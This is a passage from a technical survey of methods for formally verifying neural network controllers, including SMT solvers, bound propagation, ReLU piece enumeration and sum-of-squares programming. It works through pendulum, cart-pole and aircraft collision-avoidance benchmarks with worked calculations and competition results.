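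A large margin in Ḃ doesn't always make verification easier. Ḃ is the product of the length of the gradient of B, the length of the velocity vector f and the cosine of the angle between them. If f is long, Ḃ can be far below zero while the angle is barely more than 90 degrees. A small error in the solver's approximation of the gradient can then change the sign of Ḃ. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty on the cosine, which pushes the angle away from 90 degrees.

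For plants with sines or exponentials, many researchers use the solver dReal, which works with a numerical tolerance δ chosen by the user. If it returns "unsat", the negated conditions have no solution, so the certificate is valid. The other possible answer, "δ-sat", means only that they have a solution once every constraint is loosened by up to δ, so it does not refute the certificate, as Ren and colleagues point out.

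In the worked example, the certificate B = x² − c² is valid for c = 0.9999, because at x = c the derivative is 2c(c − 1), about −0.0002. The solver looks for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0, and there is none. With δ = 0.001, however, the loosened condition allows Ḃ ≥ −0.001, which x = 0.9999 satisfies, so dReal may return "δ-sat" for a correct certificate. With c = 0.9, the derivative is −0.18, too far below zero for the tolerance to matter.

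The solver Z3 solves polynomial constraints exactly, rather than within a tolerance, so if the plant is polynomial and the networks use ReLU, any solution it finds is a real counterexample. This exact procedure does not cover the sine in a pendulum's dynamics or the sine and cosine in a Dubins car's.

The main weakness of this family of methods is that they scale poorly. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) ran dReal on a polynomial system with two variables. dReal exceeded their three-hour limit once the certificate had a single hidden layer of 64 neurons.

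The solver also needs an explicit formula for the closed loop, which is a problem for safety filters because they compute the input by solving an optimisation problem at each state. Substituting the unfiltered controller can cause a valid certificate to be rejected. In an obstacle-avoidance problem, dReal rejected a certificate because the nominal controller gave an input that violated the safety condition at one state, although zero input would have satisfied it. The certificate was a valid control barrier function, and the filter would have replaced the unsafe input.

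### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the input region into many small cells and computes fast, approximate bounds on each, instead of using the general solver. The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), it takes a function, a box of inputs, a set of permitted outputs and a time limit, and it returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

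*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the function as a computation graph, a chain of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications, ReLUs and sines. The function F can therefore combine the controller, the plant and the certificate rather than being a single network. The task is to show that F is positive on the whole box.

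The tool first computes a linear function that lies below F everywhere on the box. A linear function takes its minimum at a corner of the box, which the tool finds by using the lower limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each variable with a negative one. If the minimum is positive, F is positive throughout the box and no further work is needed there. If not, the tool splits the box and repeats the calculation on the parts, where the linear bounds fit more closely. Graphics processors can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

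This procedure can prove the third barrier condition for B = x² − 0.81, which requires Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, the earlier bound ẋ ≤ 0 shows only that Ḃ = 2xẋ is at most zero, which doesn't prove the strict inequality. Repeatedly halving the part that contains 0.9, where B = 0, gives the cell from 0.875 to 0.9375 after four splits. In this cell, both neurons are on, u is exactly −1 and ẋ = x − 1 is at most −0.0625, so Ḃ is at most −0.109. The other four cells need no derivative check because B has no zero in them.

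The number of splits depends on the certificate's margin. With c = 0.9999 instead of 0.9, the same procedure needs 14 splits, because the cell around c must become narrow enough to exclude x = 1, where Ḃ is zero. This takes little computation in one dimension, but in four or six dimensions the zero level is a surface, and small cells may have to cover all of it.

For a certificate network, the tool must also bound the gradient. Vertovec and colleagues do this as follows:

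1. They compute linear bounds on the certificate's value over a cell.
2. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer. They bound each matrix and then the product.
3. They replace the plant's equations by a first-order Taylor expansion with a guaranteed bound on the error.
4. They combine the bounds on gradient and dynamics into a linear bound on the rate of change, choosing the most favourable admissible input if the certificate is a control barrier function.

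The second and fourth steps multiply two uncertain quantities, and a product of linear functions is no longer linear. McCormick relaxation bounds the product with linear functions instead. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, so pq is at least the linear function p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀. Similar inequalities bound the product from above.

Vertovec and colleagues divide the domain into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and cut each undecided simplex across its longest edge. Most cuts occur where the certificate or the invariance condition is close to zero. Their method verified all six of their problems, using between 1,432 and about three million regions. They also ran dReal on the same networks for four of the problems, and it finished two.

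The same calculation can refute a certificate if it uses the opposite bounds. If even the most favourable bound violates the condition at some state, the certificate is wrong there. If neither calculation is conclusive, the verifier must split the cell again.

Li and colleagues argue that SMT solvers and related exact methods scale worse because they make little use of parallel hardware. The tutorial programme of ACC 2026, a control conference, also presents α,β-CROWN as more scalable than the classical methods. The speakers included the tool's developers, but Vertovec and colleagues used their own implementation and got results that support the claim for certificates with tanh units. The approach still requires a bounded domain, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

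### Enumerating the linear pieces of a ReLU network

Each on/off pattern of a ReLU network's neurons corresponds to a region with flat sides, and inside that region the network is linear with a constant gradient. In the worked example, B = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.9 equals |x| − 0.9 and has two pieces, with slopes 1 and −1. B is zero at x = 0.9 and x = −0.9. Multiplying the slope by ẋ gives −0.1 at both points, so these two checks prove that the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 is invariant.

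A network with N neurons has up to 2ᴺ activation patterns, but only the patterns whose regions the zero level crosses matter. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues found 1,150 such patterns for a certificate with 1,024 neurons and two state variables. A certificate with only 96 neurons, for a spacecraft with six state variables, had 207,405 such patterns.

Corners need a separate check because the gradient changes abruptly where pieces meet. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues give an example with ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, where u can be any number. In this report's sign convention, the candidate is B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, so the set to keep invariant is a diamond. On each side, some input stops B from rising. Near the top corner, that input must push the state strongly towards x₁ = 0 from either side. At the corner itself, x₂ rises at rate 5 whatever the input, so the state leaves the set.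 A method that checked only the interiors of the pieces would accept this false certificate. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues therefore solve one nonlinear optimisation problem for each piece and another for each place where pieces meet.

Ren and colleagues treat a closed loop with a fixed controller, which removes the need to check intersections separately. The plant's velocity at a corner is then a single vector, and it is enough to check that vector against every boundary piece that touches the corner. Their algorithm has four steps:

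1. Choose one state in the initial set and one in the unsafe set, and bisect the line between them until it locates a piece on the zero level.
2. Find the faces of this piece that the zero level crosses, using linear programs.
3. Move through those faces to the neighbouring pieces, and repeat until no new piece appears.
4. On each piece, check that the plant's velocity does not point out of the set.

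The second and third steps follow only one connected boundary. This is enough if that boundary encloses the initial set and separates it from the unsafe set.

The fourth step can also refute a certificate. Earlier methods for ReLU certificates used conditions that were sufficient but not necessary, so a failed check could mean either that the certificate was wrong or that the test was too conservative. The condition of Ren and colleagues is necessary and sufficient. A single boundary state at which the velocity points outwards disproves invariance, and an optimiser can find such a state without finding the worst one. Proving that the condition holds is harder because it requires the true worst case. A linear program finds the worst case for linear plants, while for nonlinear plants Ren and colleagues rely on an "unsat" answer from dReal.

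They tested 24 certificates on four systems, verified 17 and refuted 7, which shows that a trained certificate can look finished and still be wrong. The method of Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues verified five of the same certificates, all on the two-dimensional system, and neither verified nor refuted the others.

Verification takes more computation when a certificate has more pieces, so it helps to train certificates with fewer pieces. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to the loss when nearby states on the zero level have different on/off patterns. For one spacecraft certificate, a strong penalty reduced the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the certified region.

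SEEV also reduces the computation needed for verification. It finds neighbouring pieces by flipping one neuron's activation at a time and using a linear program to test whether the new pattern occurs on the boundary. It then checks simple sufficient conditions, such as whether zero control input is safe, and solves the exact problem only if they fail. It adds any counterexamples to the training data.

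All of this depends on the certificate being piecewise linear. Leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is small rather than zero, works equally well. A tanh network has no linear pieces to enumerate, and Zhang, Qin and colleagues leave exact verification of such networks as an open problem.

### Sum-of-squares programming

Sum-of-squares programming, the oldest of the certificate methods here, uses polynomials instead of networks. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative, so the method searches for a certificate whose conditions all take this form. For a fixed controller and fixed multipliers, the search becomes a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices.

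The worked example is small enough to do by hand if the controller is u = −2x without clipping. The closed loop is then ẋ = −x. With B = x² − 0.81, three identities replace the three barrier conditions:

1. −B − (0.25 − x²) = 0.56. On the initial set 0.25 − x² is at least zero, so B is at most −0.56.
2. B − (x² − 2.25) = 1.44. On the unsafe set x² − 2.25 is at least zero, so B is at least 1.44.
3. −Ḃ − 2B = 2x² − 2(x² − 0.81) = 1.62. Wherever B = 0, Ḃ is therefore −1.62.

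Each right-hand side is a positive constant, so it is a square. In larger problems it is a polynomial, and the solver has to write it as a sum of squares. The identities hold for every x, so the proof doesn't require bounding the domain or dividing it into cells. Anyone can check the proof by expanding the brackets, if the solver's rounded coefficients can be converted to exact ones.

The restriction to polynomials rules out most learned controllers because neural activation functions are not polynomials. Clipping the input also breaks the proof above, although one could treat the three polynomial pieces of the clipped controller separately. Plants with sines in their dynamics need a polynomial substitute or a change of variables first.

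The user must also choose which powers of the variables the certificate may contain. A failed search does not disprove the property being verified, because a certificate of higher degree may still exist. Raising the degree takes a lot of computation in large systems. Writing a general polynomial of degree eight as a sum of squares requires a matrix with 15 rows for two variables and 1,820 rows for twelve.

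### Claims, activation functions and refutation

A reachable-set tool that finds an unsafe run has shown that the controller fails, whereas the other methods can refute only the certificate, and the controller may still be safe. The certificate methods, as described here, also assume continuous feedback, while reachable-set tools such as CORA handle sample-and-hold directly.

| Family | Claims it can prove | Activation functions | Can it refute? |
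|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | avoidance and reach-while-avoid over a finite time | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | the controller, with a rigorously enclosed run |
| Certificate and SMT solver | safety for all time | dReal: ReLU and smooth functions; Z3: ReLU, with polynomial plants | the certificate, with Z3; a "δ-sat" from dReal is not enough |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | safety for all time, through a certificate on a bounded domain | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, arctan, GELU and others | the certificate, with a violating state |
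| Enumeration of linear pieces | safety for all time, through a piecewise linear certificate | ReLU and leaky ReLU in the certificate | the certificate, with a violating boundary state |
| Sum-of-squares programming | safety for all time, for polynomial closed loops | none of the usual ones | no |

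## The inverted pendulum

An inverted pendulum stands above its pivot, so gravity pulls it away from the vertical. Benchmarks with this name include a single rod with a motor at the pivot, two linked rods with two motors, and a pole on a moving cart.

### The equation of motion

For a rotating body, moment of inertia times angular acceleration equals the total torque. In the simplest version, a ball of mass m sits at the end of a massless rod of length L, so its moment of inertia about the pivot is mL². When the rod leans at an angle θ from the upright position, the ball's weight mg acts at a horizontal distance L sin θ from the pivot and exerts a torque mgL sin θ. The motor adds a torque T and friction subtracts cθ̇:

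mL²θ̈ = mgL sin θ + T − cθ̇.

Dividing by mL² gives the equation of the Single Pendulum benchmark. The gravity term has the same sign as θ, so gravity pushes the rod further in the direction it leans. Near the upright position, sin θ is close to θ, so without torque or friction a small lean grows roughly in proportion to e^(t√(g/L)).

With the values Sasaki and colleagues use (m = L = 0.5, g = 1, c = 0), the equation of motion becomes θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T, and a small lean doubles about every half second. A real pendulum half a metre long would fall about three times as fast, because g is 9.8 rather than 1.

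### A start outside the permitted band

In the 2026 competition instance, θ starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) and θ̇ between 0 and 0.2 radians per second, so the rod leans far over and may still be falling. From 0.5 to 1 second, θ must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The benchmark sets no limit on the torque or the velocity and requires nothing after the first second. A controller can therefore pass even if the rod is about to swing past the upright position at the 1-second mark.

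Every starting angle lies on or above the upper edge of the permitted band, which rules out a plain barrier certificate. The certificate must be at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, but a starting state with θ = 1.1 would belong to both. Adding a clock as a third state variable τ, with τ̇ = 1 and τ = 0 at the start, removes the conflict. A state is then unsafe only if τ is between 0.5 and 1 and θ is outside the band, so the two sets no longer overlap. The certificate now has three inputs instead of two, and a proof for the sample-and-hold loop must also track the torque currently applied.

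Reachable-set tools avoid this complication because each enclosure covers a known time interval. The script in JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum*, a documentation page for the benchmark, ignores every enclosure that ends by 0.5 seconds and checks whether any of the others intersect θ ≤ 0 or θ ≥ 1.

### The torque the task needs

The hardest starting state is the corner with θ = 1.175 and θ̇ = 0.2. Suppose the motor applies a constant torque from there. In half a second, the initial velocity alone would carry the rod 0.1 radians further out, to 1.275. A constant angular acceleration a changes the angle by a × 0.5²/2 = 0.125a, so reaching θ = 1 by then requires a = −0.275/0.125 = −2.2.

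Gravity works against this. During the motion, sin θ stays between 0.84 and 0.93, and its average is about 0.92 when earlier moments are weighted more, since an early push has longer to act. Gravity therefore adds about 1.84 to the acceleration, and solving 1.84 + 8T = −2.2 gives T ≈ −0.5. For comparison, a torque of −0.23 would just hold the rod still at 1.175.

A constant torque of −0.5 meets the whole requirement from this corner, with the rod at about 0.2 after one second. From the opposite corner, where θ = 1 and θ̇ = 0, the same torque sends the rod past the upright position to about −0.3, which breaks the lower limit. No single constant torque works for both corners. The controller has to push hard at first and then ease off or brake.

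### A verdict that depends on the feedback

CROWN-Reach verified the instance in 0.65 seconds, and CORA and JuliaReach each took about 4.1 seconds on the same server. JuliaReach's developers split the initial set by hand into 12 unequal boxes, with the smallest at the worst corner. A year earlier, JuliaReach had needed 11 seconds for the same problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the speedup to a rewrite of its Taylor-model libraries.

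The network passes by a narrow margin. JuliaReach includes a second scenario, in which the rod starts at θ = 1.2 and θ̇ = 0.2. There, the rod is still above the limit between 0.5 and 0.509 seconds, and the tool refutes the controller. The two starting angles differ by only 0.025 radians, or 1.4 degrees. By the same calculation as before, a constant torque of about −0.53 would have brought the rod below the limit in time, so the network failed at a feasible task.

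With so little margin, small changes in the model can reverse the result. immrax refuted the network in 0.03 seconds under continuous feedback. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already traced the disagreement to this modelling difference when immrax first took part.

The controller with more up-to-date information does worse, probably because the network reduces its torque as the rod rises. Under sample-and-hold, the applied torque is up to 0.05 seconds old. It was computed when the rod leaned further, so it is slightly stronger than the up-to-date value, which helps here. Suppose the torque weakens steadily from −0.75 to −0.25 over the first half second. Holding each value then makes the torque 0.025 stronger on average and the rod's angle about 0.025 radians smaller at the deadline, which is as large as the gap between the starting angles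 1.175 and 1.2.

As the interval between readings shrinks, the sample-and-hold loop approaches continuous feedback, so running this network on faster hardware could violate a property that three tools had proved.

The discrete-time version of Akinwande and colleagues probably fails for another reason. Forward Euler moves the rod at the velocity it had at the start of each step, so it ignores any speed gained during the step. Over ten steps, an acceleration a changes the angle by 0.1125a instead of 0.125a. With a = −2.2, the rod ends almost 0.03 radians too high, so the controller would need a torque of about −0.54 to meet the deadline.

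### Safety for all time, and under noise

Other researchers ask for a guarantee without a deadline, usually around the upright position:

- Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, train a control barrier function and verify it.
- Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, look for an invariant set of a loop with a fixed controller.
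- Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, add random noise and compute a lower bound on the probability of staying safe.
- Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a Lyapunov function, which is positive away from a target state and decreases along trajectories, so that the state also approaches the target.

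| | Wang and colleagues | Vaisi and colleagues | Mazouz and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | continuous | steps of 0.01 s | discrete | continuous |
| Domain | θ within ±π, θ̇ within ±5 | both within ±π/4 | same as the safe set | θ within ±π, θ̇ within ±3 |
| Safe set | θ within ±5π/6, θ̇ within ±4 | both within ±π/6 | θ within ±π/15, θ̇ within ±1 | the whole domain |
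| Initial set | none given; the certified set serves | none given; the certified set serves | θ within ±π/36 | none given; the certified set serves |
| Input limit | ±12 | ±10 | ±1 | ±15 |
| Networks | certificate with 36 tanh units | controller with 5 ReLU units, certificate with 20, plant model with 64 | plant and controller in one network, one to five layers of 64 ReLU units | Lyapunov function with two to four layers, and a controller |

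Wang and colleagues model the pendulum as a uniform rod rather than a ball on a massless rod. Its moment of inertia is ml²/3 and its weight acts halfway along, so with m = l = 1 the equation becomes θ̈ = 14.7 sin θ + 3u − 0.3θ̇. Gravity exerts a torque of at most 4.9, so a motor with a limit of 12 can hold the rod at any angle. But at the highest permitted speed, 4 radians per second, the rod turns about 0.3 radians before the motor can stop it. If it is moving outwards at that speed and is closer than this to the edge of the safe set, it will leave the set whatever the controller does, so the certified set must be smaller than the safe set.

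Their program checks the certificate every 20 rounds of training and adds the centre of each failed cell to the training data. It produced a verified certificate after 240 rounds and 1,214 seconds of training and checking. When an SMT solver did the checking instead, the program reached its iteration limit after 5,312 seconds without a verified certificate. The method needs bounds on the plant's motion in each cell, which can come from Taylor models or sampling. Sampled bounds can miss the extreme value, so only the Taylor models give a proof. The guarantee also assumes continuous feedback, and Wang and colleagues call the gap between continuous controllers and digital hardware an open question. The reversal in Single Pendulum shows that this gap can change the verification result.

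Vaisi and colleagues use a method that requires the whole closed loop to be a ReLU network, so they trained a network to imitate the pendulum's equations at 2,000 sampled points and verified the loop with that network as the plant. The two stages of the proof took 1.2 and 8.3 seconds. Because the model runs in discrete time steps, they also had to rule out jumps from the certified set to a separate region where the certificate is negative. The proof applies to the learned model, and extending it to the pendulum would require a guaranteed bound on the model's error. A verifier could then treat the error as a disturbance, as Wei and colleagues suggest for uncertain plants.

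Mazouz and colleagues report a probability bound of 0.995 for the plant network with one hidden layer and 0.919 for the one with two, using 480 cells. These figures appear to cover only a single time step. For the network with two hidden layers, β is 0.079, so the bound over H steps, 1 − (γ + βH), could be at most 0.842 for two steps and 0.21 for ten. Mazouz and colleagues then add a second controller that intervenes only in cells where the risk is too high. This reduces β to about 10⁻⁶, which would keep the bound useful for thousands of steps.

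Wei and colleagues add a disturbance torque of 0.1 sin(2πt) − 0.1θ̇, whose second term is friction. Their certified invariant sets cover 72 to 75 percent of the domain, compared with 23 percent for a standard controller designed from the linearised equations and 29 percent for an earlier neural method. Checking that the function decreases took about 0.7 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 4 to 9 seconds for α,β-CROWN. With the smallest network, dReal took about 989 seconds in the two runs it finished and exceeded an hour in the other two. With larger networks, it never finished within an hour.

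The proof does not require the function to decrease within a distance of 0.3 from the upright state, where the disturbance can outweigh the controller. It therefore guarantees only that the rod ends up near the upright position. The checking algorithm can also accept violations up to a small tolerance, but the proof still holds if the required rate of decrease is larger than that tolerance.

These problems differ in how strong the motor is relative to gravity. The torque limit is about 2.4 times the largest torque from gravity in Wang et al., 1.5 times in Wei et al. and almost equal to it in Vaisi et al. A larger certified set may therefore reflect a stronger motor rather than a better method.

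### The double pendulum

The competition's double pendulum has two links of length L, a mass m at the end of each, and two torques. With the same parameters as Single Pendulum, and so no friction, its equations are

2θ̈₁ + θ̈₂ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) − θ̇₂² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 4 sin θ₁ = 8T₁

θ̈₁ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) + θ̈₂ + θ̇₁² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 2 sin θ₂ = 8T₂.

The cosine terms couple the links' accelerations, and the squared-velocity terms account for the forces that each swinging link exerts on the other. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1.0 and 1.3. The benchmark supplies two controllers with different requirements.

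| | "Less robust" controller | "More robust" controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time span | 0 to 1 s | 0 to 0.4 s |
| Limits on all four variables | −1.7 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Control interval | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| CORA | unknown, 5.6 s | falsified, 5.6 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 67 s | falsified, 1.2 s |
| JuliaReach | verified, 825 s | falsified, 0.4 s |

The result is the opposite of what the controllers' names suggest, but the "more robust" controller has a much harder task. At the upper corner of the initial set, an angle of 1.3 radians increases at 1.3 radians per second. Stopping it at 1.5 radians takes a constant deceleration of 1.3²/(2 × 0.2) = 4.2 rad/s², while a limit of 2 radians requires only 1.2 rad/s². The controller must also avoid braking so hard that a link's angular velocity falls below −1.5 radians per second. JuliaReach found a violation from that corner within 18 control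 periods, or 0.36 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues plot the violating run's angular velocities, which suggests that it broke a velocity limit rather than an angle limit.

The competition does not test either controller against the other's requirement, so its results don't show which one is safer. They do show how much splitting the initial set matters. CORA could not decide the "less robust" instance, while JuliaReach verified it by dividing the set into 72 boxes. The same instance had taken JuliaReach 40 minutes in 2025.

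### The cart-pole

In the cart-pole, the controller moves the cart and has no motor at the pivot. The network's output f sets the cart's acceleration to 2f metres per second squared. With the parameters that Sasaki and colleagues give, the angle of the pole follows

θ̈ ≈ 30.6 sin θ − 6.2 f cos θ − 0.2 θ̇.

Accelerating the cart in the direction the pole leans brings the pole back up. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within ±0.1, and both velocities start within ±0.05. From 8 to 10 seconds, the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001, so the controller must shrink the ranges of position and angle a hundredfold. The requirement does not cover the first 8 seconds, so it would allow the cart to leave its track, which extends half a metre to either side, during that time.

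This instance is difficult because the plant is unstable and runs for 500 control steps. Without control, a small lean grows by about 11 percent every 0.02 seconds. The feedback corrects the real lean, but an overestimate can grow at a similar rate if the tool fails to link it to the controller's response. Sasaki and colleagues likewise suggest that the frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose.

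CORA's proof for the reduced initial set, with each side cut to 40 percent, took 227 seconds. It covers about 2.6 percent (0.4⁴) of the original set's volume. Covering the whole original set would take 81 boxes of the reduced size, three along each axis, but most of them would lie further from the upright state, and the one successful proof does not cover those. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after 6.5 seconds on an instance called Balancing, apparently the same problem. JuliaReach and immrax have no cart-pole result in the 2026 report.

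Certificate methods, which do not step through time, have had more success with other versions of the cart-pole. Wei and colleagues verified that their cart-pole Lyapunov functions decrease in 13 seconds for a two-layer network and 78 seconds for a four-layer one, while dReal did not finish within four hours on any of them. They assume continuous feedback, and they trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together, in a form that makes derivative bounds easy to compute. The competition's tools were given a finished controller.

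## Collision avoidance

In every collision avoidance benchmark, a controller must keep a vehicle a safe distance from another object. The benchmarks differ in which objects move, what the controller can command and the minimum safe distance. The table lists four versions. The name also covers a problem in which a car steers around one round obstacle, which the next section treats as a Dubins car problem.

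| Problem | Controller's output | What to avoid | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | one of nine climb or descent advisories | an aircraft in level flight | avoidance for ten seconds |
| Closed-loop ACAS Xu | one of five turn advisories | an aircraft that flies straight or turns | avoidance for the whole encounter |
| Stochastic task | an action within fixed bounds | two obstacles | reaching a target first, with a minimum probability |
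| Three cars | a turning rate for each car | the other cars | avoidance over a finite time, with a minimum probability |

### The VerticalCAS model

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, introduced VerticalCAS as a simplified example based on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies level. The state has four parts:

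- h, the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, in feet
- ḣ₀, the ownship's climb rate
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation
- the previous advisory

The system has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. Once a second, the network for the last advisory takes h, ḣ₀ and τ as input and scores all nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score. The pilot then chooses an acceleration from a short list of values expressed in terms of g (32.2 ft/s²).

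| Advisory | Meaning | Pilot's acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| COC | clear of conflict | −g/8, 0 or g/8 |
| DNC | do not climb | −g/3, −7g/24 or −g/4 |
| DND | do not descend | g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 |
| DES1500 | descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −g/3, −7g/24 or −g/4 |
| CL1500 | climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 |
| SDES1500, SDES2500 | strengthen the descent to 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | −g/3 |
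| SCL1500, SCL2500 | strengthen the climb to 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | g/3 |

If the system repeats an advisory other than COC and the ownship already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. With a time step of one second, the state changes as follows:

h(k+1) = h(k) − ḣ₀(k) − ½ḧ₀(k)

ḣ₀(k+1) = ḣ₀(k) + ḧ₀(k)

τ(k+1) = τ(k) − 1

The 2026 competition report appears to contain two misprints. Sasaki and colleagues print the last equation with a plus sign, although they write that τ decreases by one each second. Julian and Kochenderfer use a minus sign, and the plots from the tool CORA also show τ decreasing. The report also gives the advisories in feet per second instead of feet per minute. A climb at 1,500 ft/s would be faster than sound, whereas 1,500 ft/min is 25 ft/s.

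The benchmark's initial climb rates, however, must be in feet per second, because the first equation subtracts them from h once a second. A programmer who compared those rates with 1,500 without converting it would simulate a pilot who never complies and keeps accelerating for all ten steps.

### What the forbidden band stands for

In the competition's version, h starts between −133 and −129 feet, so the intruder is about 130 feet below the ownship. The ownship is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. τ starts at 25 seconds and the previous advisory is COC. After each of the first ten steps, h must be above 100 feet or below −100 feet, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses.

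The band from −100 to 100 comes from the definition of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally at the same time. During the test, τ only falls from 25 to 15, so the aircraft keep their horizontal separation throughout. At a closing speed of 800 ft/s, for example, they would still be more than two miles apart at the last check. A run that enters the band is therefore not a near mid-air collision, and a verified instance doesn't rule one out, because the test doesn't cover the remaining 15 seconds.

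Julian and Kochenderfer apply the vertical limit only at τ = 0, when horizontal separation ends. The same flight can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the ownship starts at h = −129 with a descent rate of 28.5 ft/s and accelerates upwards at g/3 from the first second. It enters the band at the second step, with h = −93.5, so it fails the competition's test. After five seconds it is climbing at 25 ft/s. If it holds that rate, it is more than 600 feet above the intruder when τ reaches zero.

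### Two starting rates that no network can handle

No advisory can keep the ownship out of the band from h = −129 if it starts with a descent rate of 25.5 ft/s. The strongest climb the pilot may fly is g/3, or 10.73 ft/s². After two steps, this gives

h = −129 + 2 × 25.5 − 2 × 10.73 = −99.5.

Any weaker climb brings the ownship closer to the intruder's altitude. Even the strongest descent takes h only to −56.5 after two steps, so the ownship cannot jump across the band. At 28.5 ft/s, the range after two steps is −93.5 to −50.5.

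These specifications are infeasible, so they test only whether a tool can find a counterexample. At 28.5 ft/s, every start in the initial set fails. At 25.5 ft/s, only starts with h above about −129.5 are certain to fail, but a single such start makes the specification false.

The full requirement covers every choice of acceleration, which some tools can't handle efficiently, so the competition lets those tools fix a strategy for the pilot. The pilot either always takes the middle acceleration on the list ("middle") or takes the one that brings the ownship closest to the intruder ("worst").

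| Initial ḣ₀ (ft/s) | h after two steps of strongest climb from −129 | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | −111.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | −105.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | −99.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | −93.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach ran all eight instances and reached the same verdict on each. JuliaReach ran only the instances with the middle strategy and got the same results. No run took more than 0.4 seconds. The initial set is only four feet wide, and CROWN-Reach confirmed at each step of its proofs that only one advisory was possible, so it did not have to follow several branches.

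The tools verified the instance at −22.5, the most informative of the four, under the middle strategy. The first advisory from h = −129 must therefore make the pilot accelerate upwards, because otherwise the ownship would be in the band by the second step. DND and the climb advisories all do this. With the middle acceleration for DND or CL1500, 7g/24, h is −102.8 after two steps and −103.8 after three. With g/4, the weakest permitted response, h is −100.1 and then −97.7, so the ownship enters the band at the third step. A strengthened climb from the start would have kept it out, because those advisories allow only g/3, so the specification is feasible and the networks fail it.

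A falsified instance under either strategy refutes the full requirement, because the pilot is permitted to make those choices. Verifying an instance does not prove the full requirement, because each strategy follows only one choice at each state, while three choices per step allow up to 59,049 sequences over ten steps. Even "worst" may not produce the most dangerous sequence, since a different acceleration early on can change later advisories.

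### The original proof and its assumptions about the pilot

Julian and Kochenderfer proved a much broader claim for their networks. They divided the state space into 3.65 million cells, covering altitude differences up to 3,000 feet and climb rates up to 2,500 ft/min in either direction. For each cell, they used the network verifier Reluplex to determine which of the nine advisories could occur. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time. They then started from every cell with τ = 40 and previous advisory COC, and computed which cells the system could reach each second. At τ = 0, none of the reachable cells overlapped the band, so no near mid-air collision can occur in this model.

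The proof covers any acceleration within the stated ranges, not just three values. It fails if the pilot can accelerate at up to g/2, because the reachable cells then overlap the band. This overlap may be due only to the coarseness of the cells.

The proof also assumes that the pilot reacts immediately, and it fails again when the delay can be up to three seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer describe how a collision could then occur. An ownship slightly below the intruder is told to descend, but the pilot is still climbing and passes above the intruder. The system then reverses its advice and tells the pilot to climb, but by now the pilot is following the old advisory and descending. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft collide. The proof succeeds once a rule limits the system to one reversal.

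### Proofs without a time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid stepping through the encounter. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from an existing proof about a control envelope, which is a rule that lists the safe actions in each state without choosing among them. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving such claims about systems that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. The method has three steps:

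1. Take an envelope with a proof that any controller that obeys it stays safe for all time, together with the invariant set used in the proof.
2. Translate the envelope into a formula that states which outputs are permitted for each input.
3. Ask a network verifier whether any state in the invariant set makes the network produce a forbidden output.

If no such state exists, the safety proof for the envelope also covers the network. The third step checks only a single network in open loop, but it gives a closed-loop guarantee because the envelope's proof already accounts for the motion.

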